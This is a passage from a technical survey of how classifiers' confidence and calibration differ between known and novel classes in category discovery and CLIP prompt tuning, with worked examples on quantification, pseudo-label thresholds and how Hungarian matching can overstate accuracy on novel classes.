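The pooled error of zero depends on the mix of known and novel images. If two thirds of the images were novel, as in the unlabelled part of CIFAR-10, the pooled accuracy would be 0.767 and the pooled error +0.033, even though the classifier had not changed. The separate errors for known and novel classes would stay the same, so they are the ones to report.

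### Grouping by true class or by predicted class

In real use nobody knows an image's true group, so it is tempting to split the results by predicted class. That can reverse the answer. To see how, fill in the details of the case with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.50:

- Of the 100 known images, the model labels 90 correctly at a confidence of 0.95, and assigns 10 to other known classes at 0.65.
- Of the 100 novel images, it labels 50 correctly at 0.64, assigns 40 to known classes at 0.80, and assigns 10 to wrong novel classes at 0.60.

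| Group | Images | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly known | 100 | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Truly novel | 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Predicted known | 140 | 0.89 | 0.64 | +0.24 |
| Predicted novel | 60 | 0.63 | 0.83 | −0.20 |

When the 200 results are grouped by true class, the model is well calibrated on known classes and overconfident on novel ones. When they are grouped by predicted class instead, it is badly overconfident on known classes and underconfident on novel ones. The whole difference comes from the 40 novel images that the model classified as known, which count as novel in the first grouping and as known in the second.

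*Unleashing the Potential of Model Bias for Generalized Category Discovery* (2024) divides errors on novel classes in the same way, into images assigned to known classes and images assigned to the wrong novel class. Errors of the second kind lower accuracy but leave the image in the novel group. Errors of the first kind move it to the known group, so the more a classifier favours known classes, the more the grouping by predicted class differs from the grouping by true class.

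Images can legitimately be grouped by either predicted class or true class. A biologist who reads "type 3" on the screen wants to know how often that label is right, and grouping by predicted class shows this. Grouping by true class is necessary to find out how training affected images of novel classes.

### When one group is small

Binned calibration error makes small groups look worse than they are. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, describe the standard binned estimate as biased upwards and inconsistent, meaning that it need not approach the true value even with unlimited data. The upward bias is easy to see in a perfectly calibrated classifier. In a bin of $n$ predictions with confidence $p$, the accuracy still differs from $p$ by chance, on average by about

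$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}} .$$

Even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy in a bin will differ from its confidence by chance. At a confidence of 0.8, the average absolute difference is 0.064 for a bin of 25 predictions and 0.006 for one of 2,500. The binned estimate takes absolute values, so these differences add up instead of cancelling. If the biologists have few test images of the types standing in for novel ones, part of the calibration error on those types will be noise. The signed error doesn't have this bias, and using random samples of equal size makes the binned errors more comparable.

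Berta and colleagues propose an estimator without bins. Applied to confidence, it starts by fitting a function $\hat g$ that predicts accuracy from confidence on one part of the data. On the rest, with $y_i=1$ for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, it computes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat g(p_i)-p_i\bigr)\,(y_i-p_i) .$$

Suppose that predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 70% of the time. If $\hat g$ correctly estimates their accuracy as below 0.8, each correct prediction contributes −0.2 and each wrong one +0.8, which averages to 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.10, the true calibration error. If $\hat g$ gets the direction wrong, the average is −0.10. A poor fit can therefore only lower the expected estimate, so any bias is towards understating miscalibration.

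The paper also splits the total into overconfidence and underconfidence. In the first section's invented example of 1,000 predictions, these were 0.05 and 0.02. Reporting both for each group would show where they cancel out within a group as well as between groups.

### Evidence that known classes get higher confidence

In *Active Generalized Category Discovery*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained SimGCD on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They labelled a fifth of the training images in 50 known classes, leaving 12,744 labelled images and 114,371 unlabelled ones from all 100 classes. On separate test images, accuracy was 87.0% for known classes and 58.1% for novel ones. They plotted the distributions of three confidence measures (negative entropy, margin and maximum probability) and reported relatively high confidence for the known classes. They attributed this to the labels, because the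 outputs for novel classes train only on soft targets, which leave the predictions ambiguous.

They did not compute a calibration error, but their numbers allow a rough calculation. The two confidence distributions peaked about 0.5 apart, and the accuracies on ImageNet differed by 0.29. If mean confidence also differed by 0.5, the calibration gap would be 0.50 − 0.29 = +0.21, so the model would be less overconfident, or more underconfident, on novel classes than on known ones. But a peak is only the most common value, and if many novel images lay far above theirs, the means could differ by less than 0.29, which would make the calibration gap negative.

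The team then obtained labels for 500 more images, an average of five per class. Most were probably from novel classes, because the method selects images that the model predicts to be novel. The distance between the confidence peaks fell to almost zero, which Ma and colleagues count as a success. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 90.2% for known classes and 76.5% for novel ones, still a difference of 13.7 points. By the same rough calculation, equal confidence would therefore mean a calibration gap of −0.14, with the novel classes now the more overconfident group.

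Niu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OwMatch*, plot the confidence of an open-head classifier for each of ten classes, five known and five novel. Known classes typically had higher confidence, while the novel ones varied. Their method needs these averages during training, when it has no labels for novel images, so it groups images by predicted class:

$$\eta(\mathcal C)=\frac{1}{N_{\mathcal C}}\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i\in\mathcal C}\max_k p_{i,k} ,$$

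where $\mathcal C$ is the set of known or of novel classes and $N_{\mathcal C}$ the number of images that the model assigns to it. A frog that the model labels as a bird therefore counts towards the average for known classes. In the worked case above, this raised the confidence gap from 0.22 to 0.25, but it would have lowered it if the false-known errors had come with low confidence.

OwMatch's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 93.0% for known classes and 95.9% for novel ones. If the model were still more confident in known classes at the end of training, the difference in accuracy could not explain it, and the model would be more underconfident on novel classes than on known ones. Early in training, when accuracy is also lower on novel classes, the same confidence gap might be entirely appropriate. To distinguish these cases, the plot would have to include accuracies from the same stage of training.

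The confidence histograms behind the deepfake results of Zheng and colleagues support the same conclusion. The paper defines "confidence skew" as a consistent confidence gap that leads to unreliable pseudo-labels, so the harm is part of the definition. But CPL was also about 32 points less accurate on novel programs than on known ones in their benchmark, so even a perfectly calibrated version would have shown a large confidence gap.

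The CPL paper counts wrong pseudo-labels on novel images with confidence below 0.5. This count does not show miscalibration either, because even a calibrated model is wrong more than half the time at those confidences. A method can also lower the count without correcting any label, by raising the confidence of wrong labels above 0.5.

All three papers find a confidence gap. None of them shows by itself that the model is miscalibrated.

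### Evidence that novel classes get higher confidence

Guo, Song and Wang (2025), in *Towards Debiased Generalized Category Discovery*, also examined SimGCD and found the reverse. On CIFAR-10 and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 100 known and 100 novel species, negative entropy was higher for novel classes. Accuracy on known classes peaked early in training and then fell, while accuracy on novel classes rose. They concluded that the classifier is "overconfident and biased towards new categories", and that this overconfidence damages what it has learned about the known ones.

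On CIFAR-10, higher confidence in novel classes may be justified. In tests by Wen and colleagues, SimGCD was three percentage points more accurate on images from novel classes than on those from known classes, so a calibrated model would be slightly more confident on the novel classes.

The direction of the gap also seems to depend on how much of the data is labelled. Ma and colleagues labelled only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, in two classes instead of the standard five, and SimGCD was much more accurate on known classes (90.8%) than on novel ones (70.1%). So the same method can do better on either group, even on the same dataset. Confidence may well follow accuracy, which would explain why the two papers disagree.

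The CUB result is harder to explain away. In the paper's benchmark table, SimGCD is 65.6% accurate on known species and 57.7% accurate on novel ones. If the model behind the entropy plot had similar accuracies, and its mean confidence was also higher on novel species, then its calibration error was at least 7.9 points higher on novel species than on known ones. The model would therefore be relatively overconfident on novel species, which is the direction the paper describes.

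The entropy plot for CUB doesn't show whether the model was overconfident in absolute terms, because it compares entropy between groups and doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. The plotted entropies run from roughly 1.5 to 3.5. With 200 outputs, a prediction with an entropy of 2.5 can have a confidence of at most 0.65, and usually less, because that maximum requires all the other classes to share the remaining probability equally. The model's average confidence could therefore be below its accuracy in both groups.

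### Calibration errors for base and new classes in CLIP

Few papers report calibration error separately for known and novel classes, and those discussed here all study fine-tuned vision-language models such as CLIP. No paper seems to report comparable figures for open-world semi-supervised learning or category discovery.

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a frog". It computes a feature vector for the image and one for each text, takes the cosine similarity between the image and each text, multiplies the similarities by 100 and applies a softmax. Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with vectors learned from labelled images, usually 16 per class. Researchers tune on half of a dataset's classes, called base classes, and test on the other half, called new or novel classes, by inserting their names into the tuned prompt.

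Unlike in category discovery, the model in this setting never trains on images of the new classes, labelled or unlabelled, but it does know their names. In the standard test, the model also chooses only among base names for base images and only among new names for new images. This makes false-known errors impossible, so grouping by true class and grouping by predicted class give the same result.

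Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, tested seven tuning methods on 11 datasets. They found that tuned models tend to be underconfident on base classes, the ones they were trained on, and overconfident on new ones. They had expected higher confidence in the base classes. Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, repeated the measurement for nine methods on ten datasets. The table gives the average binned calibration error, in percent, for the seven methods that both papers cover.

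| Tuning method | Wang and colleagues: base | New | Ahamed and colleagues: base | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 2.95 | 13.84 | 6.82 | 12.63 |
| CoCoOp | 3.71 | 6.29 | 4.52 | 5.55 |
| MaPLe | 2.76 | 5.77 | 3.29 | 6.18 |
| PromptSRC | 3.76 | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.57 |
| ProDA | 5.11 | 4.27 | 4.02 | 9.03 |
| ProGrad | 5.76 | 4.22 | 5.15 | 4.52 |
| KgCoOp | 5.83 | 4.36 | 6.37 | 3.90 |

In the 2024 study, CLIP without tuning had an error of 3.58% on base classes and 4.43% on new ones. CoOp, the simplest method, roughly triples the error on new classes. ProGrad and KgCoOp have a larger error on base classes than on new ones in both studies. They use the untuned CLIP as a teacher, which according to Wang and colleagues restrains confidence on base classes and keeps predictions for new ones relatively reliable. ProDA has the larger error on base classes in one study and on new classes in the other.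 CoOp's base-class error more than doubles from one study to the other. The studies differ by only one dataset, which can't explain so large a change, so the details of training evidently matter as well.

Ahamed and colleagues report an average error of 4.54% on base classes and 5.98% on new ones across nine methods. Most of that difference comes from CoOp and ProDA, and without them the averages are 4.3% and 4.6%. The remaining difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of one of the other methods, which had standard deviations of 0.29 points on base classes and 0.47 on new ones. With SigLIP, another vision-language model, the errors are smaller but the pattern is more consistent, with eight of the nine methods doing worse on new classes.

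Binned errors have no sign, so other results are needed to show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On a dataset of textures, Wang and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy bin by bin for the new classes and found that overconfidence varied widely between methods. In the bin labelled 0.9, CoOp's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 41.6 points, MaPLe's by 19.1 and ProGrad's by only 1.2. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, also plotted confidence against accuracy and found underconfidence on base classes and overconfidence on new ones. This finding is not fully independent of Ahamed and colleagues' results, because the two papers share an author and most of their datasets.

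If CoOp is underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones, it may even reverse the usual confidence gap. Ahamed and colleagues report that its accuracy is 81.5% on base classes and 69.3% on new ones. If every bin erred in these directions, its mean confidence would be 81.5 − 6.8 = 74.7% on base classes and 69.3 + 12.6 = 81.9% on new ones, so it would be more confident on the classes where it is less accurate. Bins that err in the other direction would shrink this difference.

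Tuning can raise confidence in classes that it never used. Wang and colleagues found that confidence and overconfidence were higher for new classes whose text vectors lay further from those of the base classes, and that tuning widened the distance between the two sets. They suggest this happens because CLIP's image and text features no longer line up properly for such outlying classes.

Ahamed and colleagues offer a geometric account. If the text vectors of two classes form an angle $\theta$, and $\tau$ is the factor that multiplies the similarities, then

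$$\Bigl|\log\frac{p_j}{p_k}\Bigr|\le 2\tau\sin\frac{\theta}{2} .$$

Tuning can push the text vectors of base classes together, which lowers this limit and so could cause underconfidence. With $\tau=100$ and an angle of 1 degree, the odds between two classes can't exceed 5.7 to 1, a confidence of 0.85. At 10 degrees the limit is $e^{17}$ to 1, so it only matters when the vectors nearly coincide. They also report only a weak correlation across datasets between these angles and calibration error on base classes. They attribute miscalibration on new classes to tuning moving the text vectors away from their original positions. An experiment with MaPLe supports this explanation. Penalizing such movement lowered the calibration error on new classes from 6.18% to 4.28% and left the error on base classes almost unchanged.

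CoOp's calibration errors on base and new classes differ too much for a single temperature to correct both. When Wang and colleagues chose the temperature using images of new classes, the calibration error on those classes fell from 13.84% to 7.56%, but the error on base classes rose from 2.95% to 13.05%.

### Miscalibration without novel classes

Models for category discovery usually train on pseudo-labels, which may make them overconfident on known classes, the opposite of CLIP's error on base classes. *Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) examined ordinary semi-supervised learning, in which every class has some labels. On CIFAR-100, it compared a network trained only on the few labelled images with FixMatch, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, which also use hard pseudo-labels. All three methods were more accurate than the baseline but worse calibrated, which the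 paper attributes to overconfidence.

Their explanation concerns hard pseudo-labels that match the class the model already predicts. FixMatch and related methods take the pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and train on a heavily altered one. After some training, the model predicted the same class for both copies of more than 80% of the unlabelled images in use. For these images the loss is $-\log\max_k p_k$, the min-entropy, which is smallest at a confidence of 1 whether or not the class is correct.

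Minimising ordinary entropy also drives confidence towards 1, but more gently at first. When one of two classes has a probability of 0.60, the push on the difference between their logits is 0.40 for min-entropy and 0.10 for ordinary entropy. When both classes are at 0.50, the push is 0.50 for min-entropy and 0 for ordinary entropy. Mishra and colleagues argue that min-entropy's strong early push reinforces mistakes that the network can hardly undo later. For one class of STL-10, another set of photographs, they found that the highest logits for wrong classes reached about 7.5 in the baseline and nearly 12.5 with pseudo-labels.

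In *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) varied the settings of FixMatch and another method, PAWS, on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels. Settings with lower calibration error tended to give higher accuracy. This doesn't contradict Mishra and colleagues' result, because they compared training with and without pseudo-labels, while Loh and colleagues compared versions of the same method. Part of the correlation also comes from how calibration error is calculated. If a model's confidence stays at 0.90 while its accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.70, its calibration error falls from 0.25 to 0.20 without any change in how it assigns confidence.

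Neither paper includes novel classes, so their results don't show whether predictions would be more overconfident for known or novel classes. But they suggest that when a model is trained on hard pseudo-labels, its high confidence in known classes isn't a reliable target for its confidence in novel ones.

### Outliers in the unlabelled data

A closed head can only predict known classes, so every prediction it makes for a novel image is wrong. Its accuracy on novel images is therefore zero, and its calibration error on them equals its mean confidence. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 76% on CIFAR-100 images, so it was overconfident by 76 percentage points. A larger confidence gap between known and novel classes is an improvement here if it comes from lower confidence on novel images.

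Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, studied what happens when such images are part of the unlabelled training data. They trained FixMatch and three other methods on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and 50,000 unlabelled images, and then added outliers until these made up as much as half of the unlabelled data. CaliMatch measures calibration under similar conditions, but Chen and colleagues track other aspects of the predictions. Besides accuracy on clean test images, they report:

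- the mean entropy of the predictions for unlabelled images;
- a concentration index, which is zero when the average prediction gives every class an equal share and grows as a few classes take more;
- the relative pass rate, which is the share of outliers whose confidence is high enough for use in training, divided by the same share for images of known classes.

The results for FixMatch, averaged over five runs, include these:

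| Outliers (half of the unlabelled data) | Accuracy | Mean entropy | Concentration | Relative pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 0.43 | 0.14 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.022 |
| House numbers | 70.5% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.028 |

An image of a known class was about 45 times as likely to pass the confidence filter as an outlier from CIFAR-100, and about 36 times as likely as an image of a house number. Accuracy still fell by almost nine points when CIFAR-100 images were included. The few outliers that passed may have contributed to the drop, because a model with only 40 true labels depends heavily on its pseudo-labels.

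The mean entropy is also hard to interpret because it pools known images and outliers. Its rise from 0.43 to 0.69 could have two causes. If the entropy of the known images stayed at 0.43, the CIFAR-100 outliers must have averaged about 0.95, and the model was less certain only about images that belong to none of its classes. If both groups rose to 0.69, the outliers had made the model less certain about its own classes too. The drop in accuracy suggests at least some of the second effect, but only separate averages for the two groups would show how much.

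## How the confidence gap distorts predicted class proportions

Some users of a classifier care more about class proportions than about individual inputs. The biologists with new tissue, for example, may mainly want to know what share of the cells belongs to types they have already described. Researchers call this quantification, and the obvious method is to classify every cell and count the results. A classifier that favours known classes usually overcounts the known types, but the size of the error depends on the data as well as the classifier.

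### From errors to counts

Suppose a classifier receives 500 inputs from known classes and 500 from novel ones. If it assigns 20% of the novel inputs to known classes (the false-known rate) and 4% of the known inputs to novel classes (the false-novel rate), it assigns 480 known inputs and 100 novel inputs to known classes. Those 580 inputs are 58% of the total, but the true share of known classes is 50%.

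In general, write $p$ for the true known share, $f_K$ for the false-known rate and $f_N$ for the false-novel rate. The predicted known share is

$$\hat p=p(1-f_N)+(1-p)f_K,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat p-p=(1-p)f_K-p f_N .$$

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the predicted class totals. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that is only 77% accurate on 1,500 inputs but gets both totals exactly right, because it mislabels 170 inputs from each class as the other.

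Such a balance holds for only one mix of classes. With the rates above, the error in the count is $0.20-0.24p$.

| True known share | Predicted known share | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.6% | +17.6 |
| 33.3% | 45.3% | +12.0 |
| 50% | 58.0% | +8.0 |
| 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 |
| 95% | 92.2% | −2.8 |

The same classifier estimates the known share at nearly three times its true value in the first row and slightly below it in the last. Changing the decision threshold could make the two kinds of error cancel, but dos Reis and colleagues point out that the right threshold depends on the share one wants to estimate.

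### Correcting the count

Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true share:

$$p=\frac{\hat p-f_K}{(1-f_N)-f_K}=\frac{0.58-0.20}{0.96-0.20}=0.50 .$$

This correction is called the adjusted count. According to *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021), it assumes that the inputs within each class have the same distribution in the labelled data as in the new data, even if the class sizes differ. If so, the error rates measured on the labelled data also apply to the new data.

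The biologists can estimate the 0.96 by testing the classifier on labelled cells of known types that they kept out of training. The 0.20 is harder to estimate because it requires a sample of cells already recognised as novel. dos Reis and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a sensor that counts malaria mosquitoes. There are millions of other insect species, so nobody can collect a sample that represents them all.

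The predicted share doesn't reveal the missing rate either. The table shows what the correction would give for different guesses.

| Assumed false-known rate | Corrected known share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.4% |
| 10% | 55.8% |
| 20% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 42.4% |
| 58% | 0% |

From the 58% and the 96% alone, the biologists can conclude only that known types make up at most 60.4% of the cells.

We can estimate the false-known rate using stand-ins for the novel types, as in the previous section, but it is an average over novel types, so it changes with their mix. If the classifier mistakes 35% of one novel type and 5% of another for known cells, the rate is 20% when the two are equally common and 27.5% when the first makes up three quarters of the novel cells. In the second case, the classifier would assign 61.75% of the cells to known types, and correcting with the 20% rate from the equal mix would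 put the known proportion at 54.9% instead of the true 50%.

A high false-known rate also makes the correction more sensitive to random error. With the rates above, a one-percentage-point error in the predicted share becomes a 1.3-point error in the corrected share. If the false-known rate were 60%, the same error would become 2.8 points.

### Counting predictions or averaging probabilities

Counting uses only the top class for each input. The alternative is to add up the probabilities of all known classes for each input and average these sums over the inputs.

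Counting predictions and averaging probabilities can give very different results when a classifier is unsure about novel inputs. Suppose a frog photograph gets 0.40 for bird, a known class, and 0.30 for each of two novel outputs. Bird has the highest probability, so counting treats the photograph as known, although 60% of the probability is on novel outputs. A hundred such photographs add 100 to the known total by counting and 40 by averaging. Low confidence can therefore distort the count, because a known output with less than half of the total probability can still rank first when the rest is split among several novel outputs.

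Averaging the predicted probabilities gives the right share if they are calibrated on the data in question. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes this as well known among quantification researchers. If 40% of the inputs given a total probability of 0.40 for the known classes really are known, and likewise at every other value, the average of that total must equal the known share. This relies on the total being calibrated, which calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee.

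Calibration on one mix of classes doesn't carry over to another. For example, suppose a classifier gives 80% of known inputs and 20% of novel ones a 0.8 probability of being known, and gives the rest 0.2. When the two groups are equally large, 80% of the inputs with a score of 0.8 are known, so the classifier is calibrated, and counting and averaging both correctly give 50%. When only a third of the inputs are known, as in the unlabelled part of CIFAR-10, counting gives 40% and averaging gives 44%. Averaging does worse because the scores still reflect the original mix. The adjusted count gives the correct proportion, (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 1/3, but it again requires the false-known rate.

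A classifier that favours known classes may also be miscalibrated whatever the mix of known and novel inputs. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) simulates this kind of fault for two classes by adding a constant $b$ to the log-odds of one class. As $b$ grew, several quantification methods gave estimates with larger errors and less reliable uncertainty ranges. For the two-score classifier, with half of the inputs from known classes, counting and averaging produce different errors.

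| Shift $b$ towards known | The two scores | Counting | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.92 and 0.40 | 50% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 0.95 and 0.53 | 100% | 74% |

Neither averaging nor counting is safer in general. Any shift in the scores changes the average, while the count stays the same until the lower score passes one half, at which point everything is assigned to the known classes.

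Even when the predicted count is correct, misclassified cells can distort a later analysis. Suppose known cells absorb one unit more of a dye than novel cells, and the biologists compare the two predicted groups in the unshifted case. The count of 50% is right, but the "known" group is 80% known and the "novel" group is 20% known, so the measured difference is only 0.6 units. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) derives a formula for this shrinkage in regressions that compare two groups, and shows that using the probabilities instead of the predicted groups avoids it if the probabilities are calibrated. The paper doesn't study novel classes, for which calibration is hard to achieve.

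### How one threshold skews the next round of training

Distorted proportions matter during training too, because many methods train on their own predictions. To exclude mistakes, they often keep a prediction as a pseudo-label only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95. If novel images get lower confidence, a single threshold excludes more of them.

A moderate confidence gap can have a large effect on the predicted class proportions. Suppose the log-odds of the confidence follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centred at a confidence of 0.92 for known images and 0.82 for novel ones. If half the unlabelled images belong to known classes, the results are as follows.

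| Threshold | Known images kept | Novel images kept | Known share of kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87% | 55% | 61% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 7% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 1.8% | 0.1% | 95% |

A stricter threshold makes the pseudo-labels more reliable but skews the selection further towards known classes. The labelled images add to the imbalance because they all come from known classes. With the pass rates from the middle row, training on CIFAR-10 would use 12,500 labelled images, about 4,100 unlabelled known images and about 1,900 novel ones. Known classes would then supply 90% of the training images, although they make up half of the dataset.

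Training on an image that passes the confidence threshold raises the logit of its assigned class and lowers the others, while a rejected image has no effect. Training therefore seldom raises the novel-class logits and often lowers them, which tends to keep confidence in novel classes low in the next round.

The threshold can also reject correctly labelled novel images while keeping mislabelled ones. In the previous section's example, the classifier labelled 50 novel images correctly at an average confidence of 0.64 and assigned 40 others to known classes at an average of 0.80. If every image had exactly the average confidence of its subgroup, a threshold of 0.75 would reject all 50 correct novel labels and keep the 40 wrong ones. Together with 90 correctly labelled known images, this would give 130 pseudo-labels, all for known classes.

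In open-set semi-supervised learning, the aim is to reject novel images. A filter as strict as the one in Chen and colleagues' FixMatch runs would make novel classes nearly impossible to learn.

*SECOS* (2026) varied the proportion of pseudo-labelled novel images used in training from 10% to 90%. With only a few high-confidence images, accuracy on novel classes and overall was relatively low, even though those pseudo-labels were the most accurate. The paper attributes this to the much weaker training signal for novel classes. Using more of the images added less accurate pseudo-labels but raised accuracy on novel classes, while accuracy on known classes gradually fell. Overall accuracy stayed roughly stable once the novel pseudo-labels outnumbered the labelled images.

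Ordinary semi-supervised learning already has thresholds that adapt to each class. Niu and colleagues argue that these don't suit novel classes, which the model learns much more slowly. They set thresholds by group as well as by class.

### SimGCD's diagnosis

In 2022, two teams, including Vaze and colleagues, argued that trained output layers overfit to the known classes, and recommended clustering instead. Wen and colleagues, who developed SimGCD, sorted the mistakes of such classifiers into four types and measured each as a share of all images. The last column continues the example of 1,000 inputs, with an assumed 20 mistakes among the known classes and 80 among the novel ones.

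| Name in the paper | True group | Assigned to | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Old | Known | A wrong known class | 2% |
| False New | Known | A novel class | 2% |
| False Old | Novel | A known class | 10% |
| True New | Novel | A wrong novel class | 8% |

"True" in these names means only that the group is right. False Old and False New differ by 8 points, the same amount by which the predicted known share exceeded the actual share.

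False Old errors and confusion among the novel classes were common in both UNO+ and the other earlier method that Wen and colleagues examined. Within each group, some classes were also assigned far too many images and others far too few.

The second skew can be severe even when the totals for the two groups are correct. Suppose five novel classes have 100 images each, and their outputs receive 200, 150, 100, 40 and 10. The total of 500 is right, but an output that receives 10 images can be correct for at most 10. At best, the classifier gets 100 + 100 + 100 + 40 + 10 = 350 images right, an accuracy of 70%.

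Missing labels explain the first skew better than the second, because none of the novel classes has labels. The second skew can also arise without a trained output layer. Wen and colleagues applied a semi-supervised version of k-means, a standard clustering method, to the same image features, and the resulting cluster sizes were also highly unbalanced. This fits the earlier evidence that similarity between classes produces a skew of its own.

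Wen and colleagues identified unreliable pseudo-labels as the main cause of the poor results. They compared letting the classification loss adjust both the image features and the output layer with letting it adjust only the output layer. Adjusting the features consistently helped when the labels were true or the pseudo-labels were good, but with UNO's pseudo-labels it sharply reduced accuracy on known classes. The comparison is good evidence that pseudo-label quality matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of skewed pseudo-labels from that of ordinary mistakes.

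SimGCD therefore adds an entropy term that pushes the average prediction towards equal class sizes. The term reduced errors between the two groups on most datasets, but False Old errors increased on Herbarium 19, whose classes are very unequal in size.

### When matching hides the errors

Hungarian matching, the usual way of scoring these classifiers, can hide false-known errors. It treats every output as an arbitrary cluster number, even though the labels have already tied each known output to a class.

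Wang and colleagues call the result semantic mismapping. Their paper, *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, illustrates it with one known and one novel class:

| | Images of the known class | Images of the novel class |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the known output | 7 | 46 |
| Assigned to the novel output | 44 | 5 |

If the known output keeps its meaning, 7 + 5 = 12 predictions are correct. Swapping the two outputs makes 46 + 44 = 90 count as correct, so the matching swaps them. If the known class is cats and the novel one is frogs, the program labels 46 frogs as cats, and the evaluation counts all 46 as discovered frogs.

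Longer chains of reassignments are possible too, such as three outputs that each take the next one's class. Number the classes in such a cycle from 1 to $k$, so that each output takes over the next class and the last output takes over class 1. Let $n_{a,b}$ be the number of images of class $a$ assigned to the output that originally stood for class $b$. The cycle has the margin

$$m=(n_{1,1}+n_{2,2}+\dots+n_{k,k})-(n_{2,1}+n_{3,2}+\dots+n_{1,k}) .$$

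The margin of a reassignment is the number of correct predictions lost minus the number gained. For the swap above, it is 12 − 90 = −78. Wang and colleagues prove that a reassignment improves the score exactly when its margin is negative, and that every reassignment breaks down into such cycles.

Their alternative, semantics-preserving evaluation, has three rules:

- A known output keeps the class it was trained on.
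- Hungarian matching pairs only novel outputs with novel classes.
- Any prediction that crosses between the known and novel groups is an error.

In the example, this gives 12 correct predictions. The rules also work when the number of novel classes is only an estimate, because any surplus novel output or class stays unmatched.

Others had noticed parts of the problem. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier method called FRoST already kept the meaning of known outputs fixed, but for unlabelled training data that contains only novel classes. The paper on another method, μGCD, observed that standard matching can give a classifier some accuracy on novel classes even if it never uses a novel output.

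### Herbarium 19

The effect is largest on Herbarium 19. Wang and colleagues scored the same predictions in both ways, here for SimGCD with CLIP's image encoder:

| Accuracy | Standard matching | Known outputs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 64.39% | 77.34% |
| Novel classes | 38.26% | 12.63% |
| All images | 47.40% | 35.27% |

Standard matching reassigned 119 of the 341 known outputs to novel species and four more to the wrong known species. Two thirds of the reported accuracy on novel classes came from these reassignments. They also lowered the reported accuracy on known classes, because a reassigned output's predictions no longer count as correct for the known species it had learned.

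These figures set a minimum for the distortion in the class proportions. About 8,870 of the 25,356 unlabelled images, or 35.0%, belong to known species. The drop of 25.63 points means that the classifier had assigned at least 4,225 novel images to known outputs, since fixing those outputs can't reduce the number of novel images that novel outputs classify correctly. It can have assigned at most 22.66% of the known images, about 2,010, to novel outputs. It therefore assigned at least 43.7% of the unlabelled images to known species, which is at least 8.7 points above the true share.

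Unequal class sizes probably explain part of the effect. Suppose a rare known species has five unlabelled images, all classified correctly, while 40 images of a common novel species are assigned to the same output and 10 to a novel one. If both outputs keep their original classes, 15 predictions are correct. If the classes are swapped, 40 are correct, because the known species has too few images to offset the gain on the novel one. The totals for Herbarium 19 fit this explanation. Reassignment lost about nine correct known images per reassigned output, while the average known species has 26 unlabelled images.

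The ranking of the seven methods on novel classes also changed. GET, another method that uses CLIP, fell from first to fourth, SimGCD with CLIP fell from second to last, and ProtoGCD rose from sixth to first.

On most datasets the difference is much smaller. The table shows how much standard matching overstated accuracy on novel classes. It covers seven methods on each dataset except ImageNet-1K, where it covers three.

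| Dataset | Overstatement in points |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 for six methods, 2.07 for one |
| CUB (birds) | −0.30 to 1.97 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 0.18 to 2.99 |
| Stanford Cars | 1.62 to 12.29 |
| ImageNet-1K | 5.19 to 7.36 |
| Herbarium 19 | 17.40 to 25.63 |

The effect is absent on CIFAR-10 and nearly absent on the other small datasets of everyday things, whose classes are easier to tell apart. It does appear on ImageNet-1K, although most of that dataset's 1,000 classes are also everyday things. The classes are roughly balanced, but half of the images in each known class are labelled, so a novel class has about twice as many unlabelled images as a known one. This makes swaps more beneficial, as on Herbarium 19. CIFAR-10 has the same imbalance, but classifiers make too few errors on it for a swap to help.

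An overstatement of zero means only that no reassignment would have raised the score, so the classifier may still make false-known errors. The value can be negative for novel classes, because the matching maximises overall accuracy and may lose some correct predictions on novel images to gain more on known ones.

Clustering methods have no outputs tied to labels, but Wang and colleagues can still score them by using the labelled images to decide which clusters correspond to known classes. On the novel species of Herbarium 19, one such method, SelEx with an added regulariser, fell only from 30.10% under standard matching to 28.17% under the stricter evaluation. It scored well below SimGCD with CLIP under standard matching but far above it under the stricter evaluation.

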